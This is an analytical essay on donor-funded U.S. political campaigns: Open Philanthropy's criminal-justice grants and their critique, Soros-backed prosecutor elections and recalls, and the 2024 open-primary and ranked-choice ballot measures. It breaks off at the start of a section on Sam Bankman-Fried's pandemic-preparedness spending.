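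The Just Trust, a grantmaker that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative spun off to fund justice reform, has concluded that donors should keep giving even when crime dominates politics. In *A Criminal Justice Reform Funder Expands its Footprint, State by State*, it describes building a movement that can survive those periods and take advantage of better ones. Steady funding would help defend reforms, but it wouldn't have fixed Oregon's lack of treatment services or the wording of Florida's measure.

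### Open Philanthropy's programme and its exit

Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn from the ACLU in 2015 to run its criminal-justice programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a 501(c)(4) grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which had grown out of the Proposition 47 campaign, for lobbying and ballot advocacy in states including Florida, Ohio and California.

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy moved its criminal-justice programme into a new organisation, Just Impact, under Cockburn. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, reported that the programme had spent more than $130 million over six years and promised Just Impact about $50 million over the next three and a half years. They praised the team's results but said that the money could do more good abroad, for example by buying bed nets against malaria. The reversals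 in California and Oregon came later, so they can't have prompted the move.

The programme had valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and a year of jail averted at $100,000. A grant had to produce benefits worth at least 100 times its cost, after discounts for uncertainty and for other people's share of the credit. Open Philanthropy would therefore pay at most $500 to avert a year of prison, or $1,000 to avert a year of jail. In 2019 it tentatively raised its standard for new programmes to about 1,000 times the cost, because it thought the best global health charities could reach that level. With the same valuations, the most it could pay fell to $50 for a year of prison and $100 for a year of jail.

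Those limits are hard for a political campaign to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that an $11 million ballot campaign raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that winning keeps 10,000 people out of prison for ten years. The campaign averts an expected 10,000 years of imprisonment at $1,100 each. If it raises the chance of winning by 50 points instead, the cost falls to $220 per year averted. That easily meets the old standard for prison but is more than four times the new limit.

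Cockburn said in a 2020 interview that the programme's estimated return was around 250 times its cost. She thought that figure left a lot out, and that an empty jail bed might be worth $250,000 a year. Even if all the programme's benefits had come from jails, that higher value would raise the return only to 625 times the cost.

### Sempere's critique

Forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere thought Open Philanthropy should have left criminal-justice reform sooner. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), Sempere counted $199.6 million in grants from 2013 to 2021, about half of them made after the 2019 change in standards. Sempere suspected that the programme had continued because of the founders' progressive politics and the awkwardness of ending a programme built around one person.

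The critique compares costs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. Sempere guessed that spending $2 billion to $20 billion on system-wide reform would buy a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25% to 75%, 5 to 50 years sooner than would otherwise happen.

| Use of the money | Expected cost per QALY | Range |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide justice reform | $8,160 | $1,300–$290,000 |
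| Campaign to close New York's Rikers Island jail | $837 | $200–$19,000 |
| Cash transfers to very poor people | $690 | $160–$2,700 |
| Malaria nets | $245 | $90–$800 |

Sempere first estimated that system-wide reform cost $76,000 per QALY, but commenters pointed out a mistake. The estimate averaged the cost per QALY across thousands of simulated outcomes, so a few in which reform achieved almost nothing dominated the result. Dividing the average cost by the average benefit gives $8,160 per QALY. After the correction, malaria nets still look about 33 times better than system-wide reform, but the Rikers campaign looks nearly as good as cash transfers. Nearly all the inputs are guesses, so the comparison is more useful for showing how optimistic a defender of the programme would have to be than for measuring what its grants achieved.

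The main model also leaves out crime. David Roodman's research review for Open Philanthropy, *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), concluded that at current American levels, locking up more people probably doesn't reduce crime overall, because longer sentences make people more likely to offend after release. Sempere objected that such studies measure small, short-term changes and could miss the effects of a large, lasting reduction in punishment. The extra thefts after Proposition 47 give this objection some support. Other critics of the programme thought crime mattered because a reform movement not associated with public safety would struggle to keep what it won.

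Open Philanthropy replied that the apparent surge in 2019 came from recording multi-year grants in full when it made them, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. It said it had left slowly because charities and good staff would avoid a funder that might abandon them suddenly, and that it hoped the $50 million would attract other donors to Just Impact. It also said working with Cockburn had taught it much about funding advocacy. Sempere accepted the accounting point but still wondered why so many grants in 2019 had covered several years. The reply explains the slow exit well enough, but a funder that plans to leave slowly should consider the cost of doing so before entering a field.

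The grants have since become a political liability. Fox News' *Former progressive makes STUNNING admission on BLM* revisits the programme's giving to progressive groups. A spokesperson for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) responded by citing its support for the American Conservative Union, which had received $612,000 in total.

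## Criminal-justice reform through prosecutor elections

In 2015, George Soros, the hedge-fund billionaire who had helped fund California's Proposition 47 the year before, began spending on elections for chief prosecutor. Most American counties elect this official, usually called the district attorney, who can change how a law works in practice without rewriting it. Soros and a handful of other donors helped elect reformers in several of the country's largest cities. Voters have since removed some of them and re-elected others by wide margins.

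### Why donors chose prosecutors

District attorneys decide whether to charge people, what to charge them with and which pleas to accept. If a district attorney stops charging marijuana possession, the effect in that county is much like repealing the law, and no legislator has to vote for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big spending by George Soros and liberal groups fails* (2018), the donors hoped prosecutors would deliver many of the sentencing and bail policies that the donors had struggled to win through legislation and ballot measures.

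Scott Bland's Politico article *George Soros' Quiet Overhaul of the U.S. Justice System* cites a finding that 85% of prosecutors who sought re-election had no opponent. Even police groups gave little to prosecutor candidates. The Prosecutors and Politics Project's *Law Enforcement Campaign Contributions* (2020) puts their donations in its national database at just over $900,000, half of which went to 20 candidates. In 2015 Soros gave more than that, about $930,000, to a group supporting one candidate in Caddo Parish, Louisiana, who won the election.

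Big-city races also appealed to donors because the Democratic primary usually settles them, turnout is low, and few voters know anything about the candidates. Advertising seems to persuade the most people under those conditions.

Soros was the most visible of several donors. The Marshall Project's *Prosecutor Elections Now a Front Line in the Justice Wars* (2018) counts $11 million in grants by 2017 for work on these elections, in addition to the reported campaign money. Open Philanthropy gave the most, $6.6 million for "prosecutorial reform" and similar purposes. Cari Tuna also funded Real Justice, a political committee that recruited and helped candidates.

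### How Soros's committees worked

Soros paid for a network of state committees with names like "Safety and Justice", which bought advertising without coordinating with the candidates. The committees tended to enter races late and spend heavily. Scott Colom, who won a Mississippi race in 2015, told Bland that he had never met Soros and first heard about the money when someone praised a radio ad that wasn't his. In Orlando in 2016, a Soros committee bought $1.4 million of television time in the last four weeks of a Democratic primary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Democrats seek to nationalize DA campaign and a billionaire obliges*. Most of the ads attacked the incumbent, who lost to Aramis Ayala, a candidate with little money of her own.

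Philadelphia's 2017 Democratic primary is the best-documented early case. Seven candidates ran for an open seat, including Larry Krasner, a civil rights lawyer who had often sued the police. City law capped donations to candidates, but Pennsylvania did not cap donations to independent committees. Soros's committee spent $1.67 million, according to final figures in WHYY's *Soros put nearly $1.7 million in Philly DA’s race*. That was more than five times what Krasner's own campaign spent and about 30% of all the money in the race. Joe Khan, who raised most of his roughly $775,000 in the city, came second to Krasner.

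Krasner won 38% of the vote to Khan's 20%. To decide the result, the advertising would have needed to win him about 15 points, assuming those votes would otherwise have split evenly among his six rivals. This is far above the average effect in experiments on primaries, though those experiments test single mailings or visits rather than a whole campaign for an unknown candidate. Krasner also had help that money hadn't bought. The Working Families Party, a progressive group that backed him before Soros did, knocked on 70,000 doors in the last three weeks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported. Another candidate, Michael Untermeyer, spent $1.6 million, mostly his own, and finished fifth. WHYY's *Most of the cash raised in DA's race exceeds city donor limits* says Krasner might have won anyway, but argues that the ads made donors and politicians take him seriously at a critical time.

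By May 2018, Soros had spent more than $16 million on 17 races outside California, by The Marshall Project's count, and his candidates had won 13 of them. He then spent nearly $3 million in California, where his candidates lost in Sacramento, San Diego and Alameda counties on the same day. This time they were running against incumbents without a scandal, whose supporters had expected Soros to get involved. In Sacramento, police unions, prosecutors and businesses matched his money, leaving each side with about $1.1 million. The incumbents in Sacramento and San Diego put his picture on websites warning of a threat to public safety. A San Diego activist complained that the campaign had relied on television ads and then pulled them in the final week.

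### Los Angeles in 2020

Los Angeles County has about ten million people and the largest local prosecutor's office in the country. George Gascón, a former San Francisco district attorney, challenged the incumbent, Jackie Lacey. Before the March 2020 primary, a police union put $1 million into committees supporting Lacey (Los Angeles Times, *Police unions, justice reformers battle for dollars*, 2020). Lacey took 48.7% and Gascón 28.2%, which left her 1.3 points short of avoiding a second round (Ballotpedia, *District Attorney election in Los Angeles County, California (2020)*).

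Two months later a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and the race became a national cause. Gascón's side eventually raised $13 million and Lacey's raised $7 million, with 72% of Lacey's total coming from police unions' committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police cash flows to Hochman in D.A. race* (2024). A few hundred thousand dollars could hardly dominate this race as it could a quieter one. Gascón won in November by about 7 points. Soros gave $2.45 million, less than a fifth of the total on Gascón's side, so if money decided the race, it was the combined money of many rich donors. The protests and the high turnout of a presidential election would have helped Gascón whatever anyone spent.

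### Checking the $40 million total

Journalists often write that Soros has spent $40 million on electing prosecutors. The figure comes from the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund's *Justice for Sale* (2022), a hostile report by a charity that defends police officers. The charity describes its figures as minimums, but the total probably includes some money twice.

The amounts it lists add up to $39.9 million: $19.3 million from a Los Angeles Times article of May 2018, $13 million for ten races between 2018 and 2021, and $7.6 million for twelve other candidates. Three of those twelve are the Californians who lost in June 2018. The newspaper's figure almost certainly already included the spending on them, which would mean about $3 million was counted twice. That figure roughly equals the $16 million Soros had spent in other states by then plus the $2.7 million in California.

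The second problem is the report's figure for Soros's spending on Gascón, $4.7 million, which is nearly twice the Los Angeles Times' figure. According to an endnote, Soros reported a further $2.45 million after the newspaper stopped tracking donations on election day. But the newspaper later gave $2.45 million as his whole contribution, so the report may have added a running total to money it had already counted. The report would also be wrong if it treated everything the main committee spent as Soros's money. Soros gave the committee $1.5 million on 24 September 2020 (CA Justice & Public Safety's *497 Contribution Report* (2020)), but another of its county filings shows that it had received $1 million from a different pro-Gascón committee the day before.

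Without the apparent double counting, the total falls to about $35 million. The Capital Research Center's *Rise of the Soros Prosecutors* (2022), also by critics of Soros, had earlier counted at least $29 million. A fair estimate for the period up to early 2022 is between $29 million and $35 million, less than half of what Tom Steyer gave to federal campaigns in 2014 alone.

The same report's count of 75 "Soros-backed" prosecutors is even looser. The report confirms campaign money from Soros or groups he funded for only about 40 of them. It includes the rest because they attended conferences or signed statements organised by groups he supports.

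### What the new prosecutors did

Krasner fired 31 prosecutors in his first week. He told the rest to stop charging marijuana possession, to send more defendants to programmes outside the courts, and to state at sentencing hearings what a prison term would cost taxpayers. In Chicago, Kim Foxx stopped bringing felony charges for thefts under $1,000. Gascón announced on his first day in Los Angeles that his office would no longer seek the death penalty, try children as adults or ask for most of the extra years that California law adds for gang membership and earlier convictions.

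Other officials could block some of these reforms. In Houston, 15 of the county's 16 judges refused to follow the district attorney's recommendations for lower bail, according to The Marshall Project. In Los Angeles, Gascón's own prosecutors sued, and the courts ruled that he couldn't order them to ignore earlier convictions that state law required them to raise. Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson found that Krasner's decision to stop requesting cash bail for many lesser offences sharply reduced the use of bail without more people missing court or committing new crimes. But it did little to shrink the jail population, partly because most of those affected would have been released anyway.

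### What studies found about crime

The strongest evidence for the reformers concerns minor offences. Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey (2023) studied tens of thousands of nonviolent misdemeanour cases in Boston and the rest of Suffolk County between 2004 and 2018. New cases were assigned to assistant prosecutors almost at random, and some prosecutors dropped many more cases than others, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who got a lenient or a strict prosecutor. Among defendants for whom the choice of prosecutor determined whether the case was dropped, dropping it cut the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by roughly 30 percentage points, or more than half. The benefit was largest for people facing their first charge, perhaps because they avoided a criminal record.

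The estimate applies to borderline cases, so it doesn't show what happens when a prosecutor stops charging a whole class of offences. Some people might start shoplifting, for example, because they hear that nobody will charge them. Agan and colleagues therefore also studied such a policy, which Boston's new district attorney, Rachael Rollins, introduced in 2019. They found no apparent rise in local crime, but they looked at only a short period.

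Comparisons between jurisdictions have produced conflicting results. In a separate paper, the same three researchers compared crime before and after reform prosecutors took office in 35 jurisdictions and found no significant effect. Heavy quotes a 2022 newspaper article in which Soros relied on this finding to defend his spending. In *Soros’ Claim About Leftist Prosecutors Is Big Lie*, a reply for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Stimson (2022) argued that the prosecutors' policies harmed the people they were supposed to help.

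Later work gives the critics some support on property crime but not on violent crime. Nick Petersen, Ojmarrh Mitchell and Shi Yan (2024) followed the 100 largest counties from 2000 to 2020. Property crime was about 7% higher after a progressive prosecutor took office than trends in other counties would predict, while violent crime generally was not higher. Dropping a first charge may still make that defendant less likely to offend again, even if a publicly announced policy makes other people slightly more willing to steal. Alternatively, counties may have elected reformers when their crime trends were already diverging from those of other counties.

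The most alarming estimate, and also the weakest, comes from Thomas Hogan, a former Pennsylvania district attorney, who calculated in 2022 that prosecuting fewer cases had caused about 74 extra homicides a year in Philadelphia. His study period began in 2015, three years before Krasner took office, and other criminologists argued that the result depended on questionable data and a poor choice of comparison cities. Murder also rose sharply in 2020 in places where prosecutors had not changed their policies.

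### Recalls and defeats

Chesa Boudin, a former public defender, narrowly won San Francisco's 2019 district attorney election even though law enforcement groups spent more than $650,000 against him, according to The Appeal. The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund's list of Soros's direct spending doesn't include Boudin. In California, opponents who gather enough signatures can force a recall vote before the next election. Boudin's opponents raised more than $7 million, including over $650,000 from the Republican billionaire William Oberndorf, while his supporters raised about $3 million (KQED). One committee, Neighbors for a Better San Francisco Advocacy, gave $4.7 million, about two-thirds of the recall side's money, according to KCBS Radio. In June 2022, 55% voted to remove Boudin. The city's ethics commission later sought to fine the committee nearly $54,000 for not disclosing payments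 to a consulting firm.

In Alameda County, Pamela Price lost the 2018 race for district attorney despite Soros's backing, then won an open seat in 2022. Opponents began organising a recall within months of her taking office. Most of their money came through a committee set up by Isaac Abid, a real-estate investor, and Philip Dreyfuss, a financier at Farallon Capital, the hedge fund Steyer had founded and left (The Oaklandside, 2024). Gathering signatures cost just over $1 million. Both sides complained about outside money, but Price depended on it more. Davis Vanguard's *Who's Funding Alameda County DA Pamela Price Recall Attempt?* reports that about 61% of her defence money came from outside the county, compared with nearly 40% for the recall. In November 2024, about 63% of voters voted to remove her.

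Gascón lost the same day, by about 20 points, to Nathan Hochman, a former federal prosecutor.

| Contest | Raised for the reform prosecutor | Raised by the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2020 | $13 million | $7 million | Gascón won |
| San Francisco recall, 2022 | about $3 million | over $7 million | Boudin removed |
| Alameda recall, 2024 (partial figures) | $0.3 million | $2.6 million | Price removed |
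| Los Angeles, 2024 (to mid-October) | $1.2 million | $10.4 million | Gascón lost |

In 2024 the donors were mostly following the polls, so this table doesn't prove that money decides these contests. Gascón had won only 25% in the primary, and he trailed by 51% to 21% in one autumn survey. Reed Hastings of Netflix and his wife, Patty Quillin, gave $2.2 million in 2020 but $9,000 in 2024. Soros gave nothing, and a spokesman said that he was concentrating on the presidential election. The Los Angeles Times also cites an estimate by the Bridgespan Group that philanthropic spending on criminal-justice reform fell from about $416 million in 2019 to $207 million in 2022.

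The prosecutors' policies ended when they left office. Hochman cancelled Gascón's main directives on taking office, and Brooke Jenkins had done much the same when she succeeded Boudin in San Francisco. A new district attorney can reverse a predecessor's policies with a memo, while California's voters needed ten years and a new ballot measure to reverse part of Proposition 47.

### Pressure from states and from Washington

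State politicians sometimes acted against reform prosecutors before voters could. After Ayala said in 2017 that she would never seek the death penalty, Florida's governor, Rick Scott, gave her capital cases to another prosecutor. His successor, Ron DeSantis, suspended Tampa's elected prosecutor in 2022 and Orlando's, Monique Worrell, in 2023. Soros had spent about $1.5 million to help elect Worrell.

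Legislatures went further in 2023, when Georgia created a commission that can remove prosecutors and Texas allowed courts to remove those who refuse as a matter of policy to enforce a type of law. Pennsylvania's House had impeached Krasner in 2022, but the state's Supreme Court later ruled that the case had lapsed. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative advocacy group, used the $40 million figure to argue that state attorneys general should be able to prosecute election crimes when local prosecutors don't. Donors who back candidates for prosecutor because the office has wide discretion have no protection if the state then narrows that discretion, and Republican legislatures had strong reason to do so in Democratic cities.

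Since 2025 Soros's philanthropy has also come under pressure. That August President Trump accused Soros and his foundations of funding violent protests, which they deny. The New York Times then reported that the Justice Department had told prosecutors to consider charges against Open Society. Value the Markets' *Progressive nonprofits condemn Trump's targeting of George Soros and his foundations* quotes a joint statement in which groups including the ACLU and Oxfam America called this an attempt to silence critics. The accusations concerned protests, not prosecutors, but years of campaigns against "Soros prosecutors" had made Soros one of the best-known villains in Republican politics. An investigation of Open Society would also threaten grants unrelated to elections.

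### Who survived, and why

Krasner has won every election he has entered. In May 2021, with Philadelphia on its way to a record 562 homicides, he took about two-thirds of the Democratic primary vote against a challenger backed by the police union. He won the 2025 primary by a similar margin and about three-quarters of the vote that November. Alvin Bragg easily won a second term in Manhattan the same day. In 2024, José Garza easily won a second term in Austin, and Worrell won back the Orlando office from which DeSantis had suspended her.

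Rising crime can't fully explain the losses. Philadelphia had a much worse surge in killings than San Francisco, where overall reported crime was still below its 2019 level when voters removed Boudin. Gascón lost after homicides in Los Angeles had begun to fall. Visible disorder probably mattered more than crime rates, as it did for Proposition 36, which passed on the day Gascón lost. In his ads, Hochman blamed Gascón for homelessness, which had fallen slightly that year.

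Some of the wins in low-turnout primaries have lasted. Krasner has been in office for almost nine years. He had a local following before Soros spent anything, and he kept it in the Black neighbourhoods where most of the shootings happened. The June 2018 defeats in California came two years before murder surged, so the surge can't explain them. Soros's early advantage depended partly on opponents not expecting a fight, and it was bound to shrink once police unions and business donors began to expect one.

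Election rules probably mattered as much as either. Boudin, Price and Gascón all faced the whole electorate in nonpartisan votes, and Boudin and Price faced recalls, with no opponent whose record they could attack. Krasner, Bragg and Garza mainly had to satisfy Democratic primary voters. This protection has limits, since Democrats in Chicago's 2024 primary narrowly chose to replace the retiring Foxx with a former judge who promised tougher prosecution. Still, a donor who wants lasting wins would do better to compare how prosecutors can lose their jobs in each state than to look for the cheapest race.

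*Soros network rebuilds progressive prosecutor push after string of election losses* (Roberts and Schmad, 2026) reports that Soros's Democracy PAC had put $1.7 million into a prosecutor committee by July 2026, about what he spent on Krasner alone in 2017.

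## The 2024 ballot measures on open primaries and ranked-choice voting

Democratic primaries helped protect Larry Krasner and some other reform prosecutors, but another group of donors thought party primaries gave too few people too much power. In 2024 these donors paid for much of a campaign to change election rules in seven states. Supporters of the changes outraised their opponents by more than twenty to one but lost in all seven states.

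### How the two reforms work

In most states, Democrats and Republicans each choose a nominee in their own primary. Most of the 2024 "open primary" measures would have put every candidate for an office into a single primary. Anyone could have voted in it, and the top two, four or five finishers would have gone on to the general election regardless of party.

Ranked-choice voting lets people rank the candidates instead of choosing one. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and move those ballots to each voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has more than half of the ballots still in the count. Here is an invented example with 100 voters:

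| Candidate | First choices | After eliminating the independent | After eliminating the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-line Republican | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Moderate Republican | 31 | 34 | 56 |
| Democrat | 26 | 28 | – |
| Independent | 5 | – | – |
| Ballots with no choice left | – | – | 4 |

The moderate wins with 56 of the 96 remaining ballots. Under ordinary rules the hard-liner would have won with 38, and a Republican primary might have kept the moderate off the November ballot.

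Ranked-choice voting doesn't always help the moderate, though. If the Democrat had started with 32 first choices and the moderate with 25, the moderate would have been eliminated before the Democrat. Similarly, in Alaska's special House election in August 2022, Nick Begich, a Republican, was eliminated in third place, although the ballots showed that he would have beaten either of the other two candidates one-on-one.

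### Why donors wanted new rules

Most seats in Congress are safe for one party, so the only real contest is that party's primary. Reason cites a study by Unite America, the main organisation behind the 2024 campaigns, which found that 7% of eligible voters effectively decided about 87% of that year's congressional races by voting in primaries. A politician who compromises therefore risks losing a primary, as Bob Inglis did after proposing a carbon tax. The donors hoped politicians would be freer to take moderate positions if they needed support from outside their party.

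Reformers often pointed to Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska who voted to convict Donald Trump in his 2021 impeachment trial. She won re-election in 2022 under Alaska's new system, which combines a top-four primary with ranked-choice voting, but would probably have lost a Republican primary. Supporters also credit the system with the bipartisan coalitions that have run the state's legislature, but a cross-party coalition had already taken control of the Alaska House in 2017.

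Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. An Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US* covered nearly 150 races that autumn in places with ranked-choice voting. Only 30% needed a second round of counting, and just three candidates nationwide came from behind to win. Ranked-choice voting might still influence how candidates behave, since they can't know beforehand whether they will need voters' second choices. But Larry Jacobs, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, told the AP there was little evidence that it reduced polarisation or negative campaigning. In ABC News' *A national campaign to lessen polarization pushes states to ditch partisan primaries*, Lee Drutman of the think tank New America objected that the proposals made politics more complicated and weakened parties without solving a clear problem.

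### Unite America and its donors

Unite America began as the Centrist Project, which tried to elect independents. After its candidates did badly in 2018, it turned to changing election rules. It spent around $70 million in 2024. Reformers together raised about $110 million for the statewide measures, according to ABC News.

The donors included Republicans, Democrats and people aligned with neither party. Ballotpedia's *Nevada Top Five Ranked Choice Voting Initiative (2022)* lists the top contributors to an earlier campaign in Nevada, including Kenneth Griffin, a hedge-fund founder and one of the Republican Party's largest donors; Kathryn Murdoch, a philanthropist married to Rupert Murdoch's son James; and Action Now, a political nonprofit founded by John and Laura Arnold, who also funded criminal-justice reform. Money also came from Katherine Gehl, a former food-company executive who had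 developed "final-five voting", the combination of a top-five primary and a ranked general election that Nevada was considering.

The 2024 funders are harder to identify. The Nevada Independent's *Dark money dominated donations to Nevada's ranked-choice voting, abortion ballot questions* reports that most of that year's money for the Nevada measure came from groups that don't have to name their donors.

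Before the election, Unite America warned supporters in *No matter what happens* that it probably wouldn't win most of the reform campaigns and might lose all its priority campaigns on primaries. A donor could reasonably accept poor odds, because one win would change how a state fills most of its important offices for years.

### The results

The table uses official vote counts and campaign contributions from Ballotpedia's *Results for ranked-choice voting (RCV) and electoral system ballot measures, 2024*. In Alaska and Missouri, the reform side asked for a "no" vote.

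| Place | What the reform side wanted | Its share of the vote | Raised by the reform side | Raised by opponents | Result for reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Single primary, possibly with ranked voting | 41.3% | $17.0m | $0.15m | Lost |
| Colorado | Top-four primary and ranked voting | 46.5% | $19.5m | $0.65m | Lost |
| Idaho | Top-four primary and ranked voting | 30.4% | $5.6m | $0.23m | Lost |
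| Montana (CI-126) | Top-four primary | 48.9% | $23.1m for both Montana measures | $0.04m | Lost |
| Montana (CI-127) | Winners must have a majority | 39.6% | as above | as above | Lost |
| Nevada | Top-five primary and ranked voting | 47.0% | $29.0m | $3.3m | Lost |
| Oregon | Ranked voting | 42.3% | $10.7m | $0.01m | Lost |
| South Dakota | Top-two primary | 34.4% | $1.7m | $0.10m | Lost |
| Alaska | Keep the top-four primary and ranked voting | 50.1% | $15.5m | $0.54m | Won |
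| Missouri | No ban on ranked voting | 31.6% | under $0.01m | none | Lost |
| Washington, DC | Ranked voting and semi-open primaries | 72.9% | $1.3m | under $0.01m | Won |

In the seven states that voted on new rules, reformers raised about $107 million and their opponents about $4.4 million. The opposition figures are probably too low. Unite America's director, Nick Troiano, complained of "millions of dollars in opposition spending in Nevada and Montana", but Ballotpedia lists less than $40,000 for Montana. Parties can also use mailings and meetings they would have paid for anyway to tell supporters how to vote.

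The money may still have won votes. Reformers raised about $39 for every vote cast on CI-126 in Montana and about $21 in Nevada, and came closer to winning there than in the other five states. In Idaho and South Dakota, which are also Republican, they raised only $4 to $6 a vote and lost by more than 30 points. But donors may have given most where the polls were most favorable. Montana's other measure shared a budget with CI-126 and did 9 points worse, so money clearly couldn't make up for an unpopular proposal.

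### Nevada's two votes

Nevada voters must approve a constitutional initiative at two successive general elections. Final-five voting won 52.9% of the vote in 2022 but failed with 47.0% in 2024. Supporters had a financial advantage of about nine to one both times, so it can't explain the change. Leaders of both parties had opposed the measure in 2022 as well, according to The Nevada Independent's *Election 2024*.

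One likely cause is the much larger electorate in a presidential year. About 990,000 people voted on the question in 2022 and 1.41 million in 2024. If everyone who voted in 2022 had voted the same way again, the extra voters would have to have opposed the measure by about two to one. People who vote only in presidential years may follow state politics less closely, and would have more reason to reject a change they hadn't heard much about.

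The campaign had done little to reach them. The Nevada Independent's *After restructuring, are Nevada ranked-choice ballot measure backers ready for 2024?* found that the campaign's social media accounts had posted nothing since 2022. Sondra Cosgrove, who ran a local civic group that supported the measure, called the official campaign "a black box". The money arrived late. The paper's *Millions pour into groups supporting abortion, ranked-choice voting ballot questions* reports that $13.9 million came in between July and September 2024. By contrast, donors to Maine's marriage campaign had paid for public education two years before the vote.

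### Why voters said no

Several reformers blamed the losses on too little groundwork. John Opdycke, president of the advocacy group Open Primaries, told the AP that some campaigns had started too early and relied on ads without first building local support. Kyle Bailey, a reform advocate who lives in Nevada, argues in *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?* (2026) that reformers could have avoided every loss by organising for longer and tailoring each proposal to its state.

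That is plausible for Nevada and for Montana, where CI-126 fell short by about 1 point. It is much less convincing for Idaho, where the measure got only 30% even though Reclaim Idaho, a volunteer group that had won a 2018 ballot measure on Medicaid, helped lead the campaign.

Supporters also wondered whether to stop combining the two reforms. Every measure that combined them failed, according to Independent Voter News' *Parties Strike Back* (2024). The combined proposals were hard to follow. Colorado's ballot question, on the Colorado Secretary of State's *2024 Nov 5 General* page, is a single sentence of nearly 140 words. Arizona's proposal was even harder to follow because it let politicians decide how many candidates would advance, and ranked-choice voting would apply only if that number was three or more.

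Putting ranked-choice voting and primary reform on the ballot separately might win a few points, which would have been enough in Colorado, but it wouldn't have made up the difference in most states. Oregon voted on ranked-choice voting alone and South Dakota on a new primary alone, and both measures did worse than Colorado's combined one. Massachusetts has also rejected each reform separately, ranked-choice voting in 2020 and a top-two primary in 2026.

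Party opposition explains more of the results. Troiano blamed "party elites", and Meredith Sumpter, who leads the ranked-choice advocacy group FairVote, blamed entrenched interests, including several state parties. Voters who don't understand a proposal often look to politicians they trust, and in Nevada both parties' leaders advised a "no" vote. But in Washington, DC, 73% of voters approved the measure even though the local Democratic Party sued to stop it. Oregon's ranked-choice measure lost by 15 points, although a Democratic legislature put it on the ballot and opponents raised only about $14,000.

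Oregon's result suggests that voters weren't convinced they would gain anything. OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024) reports that an overwhelming share of Americans are unhappy with the country's democratic systems. But that unhappiness didn't make them want this remedy. A new counting rule helps voters only indirectly, through the politicians it might elect and the laws they might pass. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* reports that opponents had a simpler message, that the system was complicated and would confuse people. Portland used ranked-choice voting for the first time on the day Oregon voted. The city had 19 candidates for mayor, and about a fifth of its voters skipped the council races.

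FairVote's research director, Deb Otis, suggested that voters facing long ballots had "defaulted to a no position on new concepts". Arizona provides unusually good evidence for this, because voters there rejected two measures that contradicted each other. The reformers' measure received 41% of the vote, and the legislature's measure, which would have written party primaries into the state constitution, received 42%.

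Voters' tendency to favor the status quo helps reformers once they have won. Alaska narrowly adopted open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2020, and the 2024 measure to repeal them failed by 743 votes out of 321,203. Reformers raised $15.5 million to defend the system, about $48 for every vote cast. Even a tenth of the average effect found in ballot-campaign experiments would have changed the result, so this is the clearest case in which the donors' money probably mattered.

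### Many kinds of donor, few politicians

The 2024 campaigns show that having varied donors is different from having varied political supporters, although people often call both a broad coalition. Griffin and Murdoch disagree about a great deal, but their joint support didn't give Republican or Democratic voters a politician they trusted who would vouch for the change. The Koch network and the ACLU had an easier task on prisons, because politicians in both parties could vote for shorter sentences without endangering their own seats.

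Election reformers asked politicians to give up rules they had won under. Some former officeholders and dissidents supported the change, but party leaders had strong reasons to resist it. Few voters cared enough about the issue to overrule them, which made the lack of political allies more damaging. Local campaigns have been easier, with voters approving 52 of the 67 local proposals to adopt ranked-choice voting between 1965 and 2023, by Ballotpedia's count. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board suggested that the system might work better in smaller places or one-party strongholds, where most of the argument already takes place inside the Democratic Party.

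### Bans and votes since 2024

Republican legislatures had begun banning ranked-choice voting before the 2024 campaigns. Florida and Tennessee banned it in 2022, and Idaho, Montana and South Dakota followed in 2023, a year before reformers spent about $30 million in those three states. By the end of 2025, at least 17 states had bans. Missouri's is especially hard to repeal because voters put it in the state constitution. Legislators had combined it with a ban on voting by noncitizens, which was already illegal. The noncitizen provision was much easier to explain than the ban on ranked-choice voting.

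Alaska's reformers used the same technique in 2026, when opponents tried again to repeal the system. The repeal would also have ended rules that require political groups to disclose the true source of their money. The reformers' website, No On 2, put that issue first and warned about "outside billionaires". Elon Musk had given $1.5 million to the repeal side, according to Raw Story's *World's wealthiest man launches massive cash attack on vulnerable red state voting* (2026). The reform side still outspent the repeal side at the end, by $2.09 million to $242,000 over about ten days, according to Alaska News' *No on 2 spends $2.1 million in about 10 days* (2026).

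*Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that Alaskans voted 53.5% to 46.5% against repealing ranked-choice voting, in the unofficial count of 13 November 2026. *Alaskans Vote to Keep Their Model Election System—Again* (Sundlee, 2026) credits the system with more competitive races and more choice for voters. Voters' familiarity with the system may have helped, but so did the national mood. Trump had campaigned against the system for years, and on the same day Alaska elected its first Democratic governor since 1998.

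Washington, DC, has yet to carry out the half of its 2024 measure that would let independents vote in party primaries. Bailey hopes that the many Democrats who won office in 2026 will be more open to reform, but the result in Massachusetts, one of the most Democratic states, is discouraging. *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias 2026) reports that 61% of the state's voters rejected the top-two primary in November 2026, while 56% approved election-day voter registration.

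## Sam Bankman-Fried and pandemic preparedness in 2022

Unlike election reform, pandemic prevention had no organised opponents. In 2021 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother, Gabe, lobbied Congress for $30 billion to prevent the next pandemic. When that failed, Sam spent heavily to elect Democrats who might make prevention a priority. Congress provided very little of the money, and the candidate he spent most on lost by two to one.

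### Effective altruism and the $30 billion request

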